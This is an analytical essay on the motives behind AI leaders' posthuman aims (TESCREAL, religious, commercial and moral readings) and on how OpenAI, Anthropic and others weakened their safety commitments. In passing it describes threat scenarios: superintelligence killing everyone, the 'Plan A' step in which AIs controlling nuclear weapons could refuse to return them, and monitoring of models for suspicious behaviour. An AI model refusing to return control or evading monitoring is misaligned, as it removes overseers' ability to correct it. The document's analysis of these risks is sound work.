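Even readers who agree about what Altman, Musk and other AI leaders have said disagree about why they say it. Some critics trace the posthuman aims to a group of linked ideologies, some to a religious hope of salvation, and some to the need for money and power. Defenders answer that a posthuman future could be good, and that the people who praise it may be sincere. The explanations overlap, since people can believe in what they are selling, but they lead to different expectations about how AI leaders will behave.

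### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, coined the acronym TESCREAL to save space. As they explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they were writing a paper on the thinking behind AGI and kept having to list every movement that each person belonged to. They published the paper in 2024. The letters stand for seven overlapping ideologies:

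- Transhumanism, which Huxley popularised in the 1950s.
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres calls it very libertarian and notes that Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* was on its official reading list.
- Singularitarianism, a version of transhumanism that puts special weight on the intelligence explosion.
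- Cosmism, in the modern form set out by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which adds settling space and re-engineering the universe itself.
- Rationalism, a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to improve how people reason and make decisions.
- Effective altruism, which tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority.

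Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism the part that ties the others together. Longtermism also supplies the arithmetic. By one estimate Torres cites, 10⁵⁸ people could live in the accessible universe, while about 1.3 billion people now live in multidimensional poverty. Suppose somebody could lower the risk of human extinction by only one part in 10⁴⁰. The expected number of future people would then rise by

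10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸

which is more than 100 million times the number of people alive today. On this reasoning, getting AGI right matters more than almost anything else, because a good AGI would let all those people exist and a bad one would prevent it.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a detailed reply to Torres in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan says that longtermist philosophers generally treat such sums as paradoxes and look for ways out of them. Brennan adds that people who have rearranged their lives around AI mostly expect it soon and think it is dangerous, so they don't need enormous numbers to justify worrying about it. Brennan therefore thinks the real dispute is about facts. On this view, if AI might kill everyone within 30 years, it is more urgent than climate change, whatever one thinks about people in the far future.

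The most serious charge in the 2024 paper concerns eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) describes two waves of eugenics. The first, beginning with Francis Galton, tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of changing people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism connects the two, because first-wave eugenicists such as Huxley developed it. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected a subtle link between eugenics and AGI but found a direct one when she read a 2007 book on AGI co-written by Goertzel, who wanted AGI to create posthumans.

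One objection to comparing transhumanism with eugenics is that transhumanists reject coercion. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes the extropian Max More as expecting parents to choose their children's genes with "no authoritarian government control". This is a large difference, since forced sterilisation was among the worst things eugenicists did. Gebru and Torres reply that eugenicist attitudes survived the change of method. They point to a preoccupation with IQ in the movements they call the TESCREAL bundle, and to approving citations of Charles Murray, whom they regard as a racist. Torres also doubts that a "liberal" eugenics would remain liberal in practice.

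These replies support criticism of the culture in some of these communities. They are much weaker evidence about the aims, because a person can hope to upload minds without ranking living people by IQ. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also doesn't rely on heredity. An idea's origins can be a reason to examine it more carefully, but they can't show that the idea is wrong or that an executive who holds it shares the prejudices of its earlier proponents.

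### Money, friendship and disagreement

Financial and personal ties are easier to check. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Musk and the investor Peter Thiel helped fund DeepMind, and Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later committed an enormous fraud, invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic. Jaiswal lists Musk, Thiel, Altman, Andreessen and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin among the people whom Gebru and Torres connect with the bundle or its vision of the future. Together, the wealthy people on the full list have given the bundle tens of billions of dollars.

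Some of that money has paid for opposition to superintelligence. The reading list on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page includes a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute from the cryptocurrency tycoon Buterin. The institute later published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. If money from the bundle helps some people build superintelligence and others campaign against it, membership in the bundle does not show which of the two a donor wants.

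Brennan makes the same point about people. Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the bundle. But Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies.

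People in the bundle can disagree sharply, as they did in November 2026. Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger, had argued against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign and warn the public. He wanted to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026) replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C sounds wiser than a nationalist plan to dominate the world through AI, but the two are functionally "basically the exact same thing". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly advised anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone to "maybe stop doing that" in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

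Torres answers that accelerationists and "doomers" imagine much the same utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Brennan partly agrees, and compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would stand out to a medieval peasant visiting America. An outsider to Silicon Valley would likewise notice that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect intelligence descended from humanity to spread across the stars. The idea of a bundle helps explain what these people take for granted when they argue, but it is much less useful for explaining what they do, because two people who imagine the same utopia but disagree about the danger may work to stop each other.

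Torres has since broadened the claim. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) writes that every major company racing to build superintelligence came directly out of the TESCREAL movement and was founded to realise its vision, and that profit became important only after ChatGPT. This is plausible for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta began as a social network and Alibaba as an online marketplace. Torres also now defines TESCREAL as the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley and a "TESCREAList" as anyone who accepts it, which makes it almost true by definition that Silicon Valley's leaders are TESCREALists.

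### Replacing humans or turning them into something else

When journalists began writing about successionists in 2026, Torres worried readers would think that no one else in Silicon Valley wanted humanity to end. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes two groups, both of which Torres calls "pro-extinctionist". Successionists want to build new, autonomous AIs that would displace people. Most TESCREALists, by Torres's account, dislike that idea and want people to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds.

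The argument for using one name has two steps. People first create or become posthumans, and the posthumans then replace humanity. Torres calls the view that accepts only the first step the "coexistence view" and considers it totally implausible. Torres argues that ordinary humans would be useless in a world run by far more capable beings and would keep using resources that the posthumans wanted for themselves, and asks why anyone would expect the posthumans to keep them around for long.

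The argument about resources is weaker than it looks, at least if posthumans go into space as most TESCREALists hope. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a Type II civilisation could leave the whole planet to humans and still have almost all of the Sun's energy. But it might not do so, just as people have wiped out many species they could easily have spared. Humans who coexisted with posthumans would depend on the posthumans' goodwill or on some protection the posthumans could not remove, and believers in coexistence need to explain which.

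Torres's examples vary in strength. Altman signed up with Nectome, a startup that offered to preserve clients' brains so that they could be digitised later. Because this plan was for his own brain, it is better evidence that he wants to be uploaded than anything he wrote in *The Merge*. Torres also quotes a cautious remark by Amodei about uploads and takes transcendence to be Amodei's ultimate goal, but concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out. In Amodei's case, "pro-extinctionist" describes what Torres expects Amodei's hopes to lead to.

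*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then answered "Yes" and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres's distinction is useful here because a reader looking only for successionists would take the "yes" as reassurance, without asking what sort of beings Thiel wanted to endure.

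Using the single label "extinction" is harder to defend, because it makes everyone choosing to upload over several centuries sound as bad as machines killing all eight billion people. Uploading would also end the biological species, but nobody would be killed (unless uploading itself kills the person, which transhumanists dispute). Torres can reply that some people would refuse to change, and that what matters is what happens to them. That is a good reply, but it is an objection to forcing or abandoning those people, and a transhumanist could share it.

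### Salvation and apocalypse

The religious interpretation is older than the AI companies. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and other popular writers on robotics reproduced the outline of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief, in which the faithful escape a corrupt world and live on in perfected bodies. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, stories about a coming perfect age usually begin with a world in a "soiled state", a prophet who warns of a great event and calls people to prepare, and then a period of tribulation that leaves only the worthy.

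In the AI version, disease, ageing and stupidity are the soiled state, the singularity is the great event, and the danger of misaligned AI is the tribulation. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, argued in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that technology billionaires hope to be saved from every human limit, including death. On a Vox podcast, Sigal Samuel described how successionism borrows old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) treats the rationalist community as a source of salvation stories, with section titles such as "The prophet".

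Gebru calls the bundle "a secular religion" and says its members believe they will both build the AI god that saves humanity and protect humanity from the version that would destroy it. This describes several founders. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they feared what Google might do with AGI, and people dissatisfied with OpenAI left to found Anthropic.

Religious leaders have their own objections. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI now raised new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document issued under Pope Francis in January 2025, warned that substituting something people have made for God is idolatry. It also held that a person's dignity doesn't depend on their abilities. Transhumanists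 can accept this, but they then lose one reason for thinking that more intelligent beings deserve the future more than people do.

The American populist right has made a similar case in angrier terms. Senator Josh Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that the AI industry was pursuing a transhumanist project at the expense of working people. Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme has a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen. These critics disagree with Gebru and Torres about nearly everything else, so their agreement here is some evidence that the resemblance to religion doesn't depend on one political outlook. It isn't proof, because both groups have heard the same quotations and may have learned from each other.

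Brennan responds to the comparison to religion by saying that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. If a community working for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". Nor does a prediction's resemblance to a religious story make it false. A forecast of nuclear war also has a warning, a catastrophe and a few survivors. Believers in AI can also point to results. Buterin says that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024, and that by 2026 AI was proving the Riemann hypothesis.

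People who favour the religious reading can accept all this and say they are describing how people hold the belief. Torres, a former longtermist, gave the Truthdig audience three reasons for leaving: reading scholars who weren't white men, finding the philosophical arguments weaker than expected, and learning how some utopian movements had turned violent. The third matters most for judging the aims. If the reward is paradise for 10⁵⁸ people and only total benefit counts, it is hard to say which means would be unacceptable. Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of anyone in these movements acting on that logic, and that members talk openly about refusing to follow their arguments to extremes. So far the record mostly supports Brennan, though critics would count building AI that might kill everyone as an extreme act.

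### A way to raise money and power

The commercial explanation is that leaders talk about superintelligence because it helps their businesses. Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that OpenAI's mission may have begun as sincere idealism but became a means of gathering talent, money and political support, and that its wording was vague enough to justify whatever the company wanted to do next. James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), much as Belsunces Gonçalves does, that talk of a coming superintelligence adds to the power of the people who build AI.

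Gebru explains why this message might appeal to billionaires in particular. She says those who preach it tell billionaires that humanity needs their intellect and money to survive, not that they should give away their fortunes or treat their workers better. She also thinks Musk's warnings grow louder whenever someone else controls the leading AI company. She says he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training and announced xAI the next day. He actually announced xAI that July, though he had already registered the company when the letter appeared.

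Several AI leaders voiced these ideas before they had a related company to promote, which suggests the aims were not only a pitch. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Musk wanted to send a greenhouse to Mars before he founded SpaceX. In 2014 he worried that humans might be just a "boot loader" for digital superintelligence, and in early 2015 Altman wrote about human extinction. Neither had an AI company to promote at the time.

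This evidence supports the sincerity of the leaders' fears better than that of their hopes. In 2014 and 2015 Musk and Altman mostly said they feared superintelligence. Musk began arguing for a merger around the time he co-founded Neuralink. Altman published *The Merge* in 2017, the year OpenAI's founders decided that a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money. Both men may have been sincere, but by then both had something to gain from expressing these hopes.

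Reports of what AI builders say in private also count against pure salesmanship. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote in a post quoted in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) that the builders' fear of killing everyone "is not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Some people suspected that his resignation was a publicity stunt, which Solnit takes as a sign of how little the public trusts the industry. The suspicion is hard to refute, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had little to gain from an employee accusing it of gambling with people's lives.

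Defenders of the commercial reading have a better reply, which doesn't require anyone to lie. They argue that many people have had grand ideas about AI, but investors funded only a few, who then became famous. The public now hears mainly from people whose sincere beliefs also helped them raise money. Honest people can therefore still mislead the public, because equally sincere sceptics never got the money to build anything. This account also explains how a belief might predate the sales pitch and still owe its influence to it.

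The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that calling this talk marketing is too generous. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) argues that the word "superhuman" belongs to a dangerous ideology, whether speakers use it to excite people or to frighten them. She asked Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could become more than human just by solving problems faster. AI has since become far better at solving problems, so her remarks about its limits are out of date, but her question still applies because it is about what people mean by "better" when they say that something better should replace us.

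### The moral case for a posthuman future

A fourth explanation is that some people hold these aims because they have thought about a posthuman future and concluded that it would be good. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers the worry that life would lose its point once machines could do everything better than people. He answers that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, goals they set for themselves (as players do in a game) and ties to other people and to traditions. If he is right, an abundant future need not be as empty as Altman's picture of the "happy pet" suggests.

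In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander asks under what conditions people should accept AI as a successor. In one of his two stories, AIs have hopes and dreams, argue about politics, make art that humans can't understand and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He asks whether the AIs would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals, and whether they would care about art, science and philosophy.

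He doesn't expect a merger to solve the problem. People have never merged with their tools in thousands of years, although surgeons could implant swords in people's arms if anyone wanted them to. Joining a mind to an AI would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it would be unclear whether the same person remained. This is a serious objection to Altman's 2017 essay from a writer sympathetic to posthuman futures.

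Alexander's last condition matters most to him. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take their resources. The aliens are more advanced than people and probably conscious, but he bets that even Larry Page would want humanity to win. He argues that wanting to survive such an attack isn't prejudice, because the aliens would be violating people's rights to life, liberty and property. He would therefore be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace people by force.

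### Plan A and the problem of consent

The most detailed attempt to describe a good route to such a future is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, whose "Plan A" is a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not agreed to delay it. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

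1. The two countries track down about 98.5 per cent of AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect.
2. They let AI improve under a shared ceiling, and pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human minds.
3. Billions of these AIs, locked in secure data centres, work on alignment and on most other problems. Every citizen gets a dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.
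4. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Human governments go on making everyday policy.
5. Superintelligence follows, and helps humanity to plan a future among the stars.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan also spreads power widely and keeps the process reversible during the years of caution. The fourth step would be much harder to reverse, because AIs that controlled the nuclear weapons could refuse to give them back. The plan therefore depends on whether people could know that the AIs were aligned. Alexander accepts this and says that if the AIs needed until 2100 to build superintelligence safely, people should give them that long.

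The plan is also evidence against the commercial explanation. The authors moved their ideas about how to divide up the galaxies from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried policymakers in Washington "would get weirded out". People who used cosmic visions mainly to impress an audience would have put them first.

The main reply to the moral case is that most people haven't agreed to it. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres writes that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want superintelligence or digital posthumans to take over. Nobody has surveyed them all, so the figure is rhetorical, but polls show that most Americans want to delay or ban superhuman AI. Believers sometimes answer that people would change their minds if they understood what they were being offered. Coxon suggested something like this to the comedian Jon Stewart, who flatly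 rejected it, and Torres agrees with Stewart.

Plan A itself leaves most of humanity without much say. Alexander describes countries other than America and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". About four-fifths of the world's people live in those countries, and Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander also described a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI as "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He was making an argument, not giving orders, but it is fair to ask what he would want if the public chose the ban.

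The word "chosen" covers both a person's decision to upload and a collective decision to hand control to AI. Individual freedom is a good defence of merger, because one person can upload while a neighbour declines, provided that people who decline can still live decently. That freedom does not justify a handover, which would affect everyone, including people who voted against it and people not yet born. Control of nuclear weapons, for example, is not something each person can decide separately. Defenders of a handover need a separate argument, and they would have to say how large a majority is enough, and in which countries.

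### Predictions that separate the explanations

Quotations alone can't show which explanation is right, because each explanation fits almost any grand statement. But the explanations predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Ideology | A leader's ties to the seven movements are a better guide to their aims than their company's business is |
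| Religion | Believers keep their hopes when promised dates pass and the machines disappoint them |
| Salesmanship | Grand talk increases when a company needs money or political favour, and is rare in private |
| Sincere and defensible belief | Leaders delay or give up the future they want if the public refuses it |

The leaders' statements fit the prediction about ideology only moderately well. Zuckerberg, who has few known ties to the bundle, describes the most ordinary future of any of the leaders, as the prediction implies. But Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who has no obvious connection to these movements, spoke of interstellar travel, and Musk's aims in space match his business at least as well as they match his friendships.

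The decisive test of the religious reading would be whether believers kept their hopes through a long period of disappointing progress in AI. They have had little occasion to show this, because AI has recently advanced faster than many people expected.

The evidence that these aims are salesmanship is mixed. Posthuman hopes are missing from the founders' emails about how to set up OpenAI, and Altman wrote more about abundance and less about merging with machines after ChatGPT gave him a mass audience. Both facts fit the salesmanship explanation, but the private fears that Coxon described do not.

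The last prediction is the hardest for the leaders to meet. Altman and Brockman have written that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as a defensible belief would require. But no government has put superintelligence to a vote, so none of the leaders has yet had to choose between pursuing the future they want and accepting the public's rejection of it.

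## The aims compared with the companies' safety commitments

AI companies have already had to decide whether to keep promises that would require a far smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence. Many of these promises are in safety frameworks, which are companies' published rules on what protections each dangerous capability requires. Others are in charters, announcements and agreements with regulators. By mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened promises to stop if their AI became too dangerous, while adding new promises to test, monitor and report.

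### OpenAI's charter and "Our principles"

In its charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks the company's documents, dates the charter to April 2018.

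In its charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if the rival was likely to build AGI within about two years. Five years later, Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this promise, along with a cap on what shareholders could earn, as evidence that OpenAI's structure gave it the right incentives. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, and it would never have to help anyone if it believed it was ahead. By October 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, which put his company close to the two-year trigger by his own estimate, and OpenAI was still competing with it.

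In "Our principles", published in April 2026, Altman left out the charter clause. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He predicted cooperation but specified no trigger and did not promise that OpenAI would step aside. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) pointed out the omission. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he neither mentioned the charter nor explained why the clause was missing.

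The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* gave a commercial explanation for the new document. Altman contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which everybody can use it, but doesn't discuss a market with many competing suppliers, so OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still present itself as spreading power. He also uses the goal of universal prosperity to justify OpenAI buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small.

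The charter is still in force in a limited sense. California's attorney general agreed, on certain conditions, not to object when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. Under their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the restructured company must publish the charter, which the parties describe as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after Altman published the new principles. But a court might not treat OpenAI's commitment to publish the charter as a duty to assist a rival. The parties also did not specify whether OpenAI may revise the charter first.

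Other parts of the agreement are stronger. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. These terms are among the closest to binding of AI companies' safety promises, because somebody outside the company can try to enforce them. However, they do not say when the committee must halt a release.

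### The word "safely"

OpenAI's nonprofit must describe its mission on its annual tax return, and the tax authorities can use that description to judge whether it deserves its tax exemption. Willison's *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* compares the returns for 2016 to 2024. In the 2024 return, OpenAI cut the description to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

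OpenAI added the word "safely" to the mission statement in its return for 2022 and dropped it for 2024, as Willison's comparison and the list in Gioino (2026), *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, both show. The returns before 2022 mentioned "safe AI technology", so the one for 2024 was the first with no reference to safety. Gioino mistakenly reported that "safely" had been in every previous return.

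The deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI's aims changed. The new sentence is nearly identical to the mission in the 2018 charter, which also says that OpenAI will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". In a statement that Gioino quotes, OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal". The less famous deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which OpenAI had used to describe itself until 2023, is more revealing. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company and removed the cap on investors' profits, a cap that Altman had cited as a safeguard in 2023.

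Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed that "safely" was missing from OpenAI's mission, argued that it would be hard to hold the company's boards accountable for safety if their mission didn't mention it. His objection matters more because the California agreement lets directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. The attorney general could still argue that a catastrophe doesn't benefit humanity, but he would have an easier case against a merely reckless release if the mission included "safely".

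### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over the next four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, whose leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received close to the promised amount, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Five of them said the problem grew worse after the board, with Sutskever's vote, tried and failed to remove Altman in November 2023. Another said it had existed from the start. When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

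One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or almost nothing until the last year. OpenAI later said it was still upholding the commitment, which it treated as applying to safety research in general, although it had made the promise in 2023 while announcing this particular team.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had ten times as much by 2027, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2 per cent of the total. OpenAI could have kept this promise without anyone else's cooperation, and its failure to deliver even that much is hard to blame on competitors or new knowledge.

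### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to add stricter safeguards if a model reached a specified capability level, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the policy included a commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe.

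The policy led Anthropic to build filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, which it activated in May 2025 to meet its third safety level. Anthropic has also made the rules easier to follow, according to its published record of revisions. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would prevent rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, it amended the security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models from sophisticated insiders. Both changes were small and may have been sensible, but Anthropic made them while it was finding out how hard the rules were to meet.

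A much larger change came on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but promised to follow them when it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. It also set public safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments", and committed to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

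Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite in an accompanying post. Tests of dangerous capabilities had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials could give better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might be more than any single company could put in place. Anthropic quoted the research organisation RAND as saying that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

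Its central argument was that if one company stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

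This argument depends on how close the competitors are. If the leader stops, progress at the frontier slows to the pace of the next company, and the world gains the time that company needs to catch up. That might be years if the leader is far ahead, or only weeks if it isn't. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the unconditional promise before that promise had forced it to stop.

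People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, says Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had promised to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what competitors did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers outside the company think it broke its commitments. Anthropic may have complied with the policy as written, but because it could rewrite the policy by itself, the policy only stated its intentions, and people had relied on it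 as a firmer commitment.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's list of capabilities that call for stronger safeguards includes the ability to fit two years of AI progress, at the average speed of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant doubling the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. This threshold is the most relevant to superintelligence because it concerns recursive self-improvement.

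On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its newest model did not cross an earlier threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing for its share sale, it said it had met the new threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models.

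Five days earlier METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, had estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. Its estimate covers a narrower set of abilities than the threshold and uses a different baseline, so it doesn't show that current models had already crossed that threshold. But it does make Anthropic's decision look more like a response to a change already under way than a precaution against a distant possibility. METR also said that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration. That is a poor start for the reports that partly replaced the promise to pause, although outside review did catch the problem.

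Under the February policy, Anthropic planned to respond to reaching the threshold with ambitious security research and comprehensive records of its AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also planned systematic tests of its models' alignment, and an internal team better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. None of this requires Anthropic to slow down, whereas under the old policy, as Semafor described it, reaching a threshold could have stopped training. Anthropic wrote that it could not guarantee the safety of AI this advanced by itself.

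Anthropic was also describing recursive self-improvement to its investors as a way to succeed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that "closing the loop" is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic therefore treats much the same development as both a danger and a commercial necessity. In April it had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

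### The AI Safety Index

The most systematic comparison of companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index*, from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The existential safety grade covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its internal monitoring, its own safety research and its support for safety research by others.

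| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

A company can lead the index without a credible plan for superintelligence, because the overall grade averages all six areas. The reviewers thought that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest mainly because of their research. They also questioned the industry's reliance on finding dangerous tendencies inside models, since "detection is not prevention". One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

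The grades depend partly on what companies disclose. The institute says it cannot easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and it had to assume that the companies' official reports were true. The institute's own position also affects the grades. One indicator under information sharing is whether a company's leaders endorsed its *Statement on Superintelligence*, so a company loses marks there for opposing a ban on superintelligence while trying to build it. This indicator does not affect the existential safety grade, but the choice of reviewers may. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of them are prominent for their concern about advanced AI. A less concerned panel might have graded missing plans for superintelligence more leniently, though it would have found the same gaps in the documents.

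Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The other companies did not, although xAI had done so in recent editions. Mistral responded through Axios that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It said that its customers can add whatever controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk. The concern about concentrated power is reasonable, but customers can also remove controls. Mistral had also not published a safety framework, which it could do while still releasing its models.

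### What the other companies have bound themselves to do

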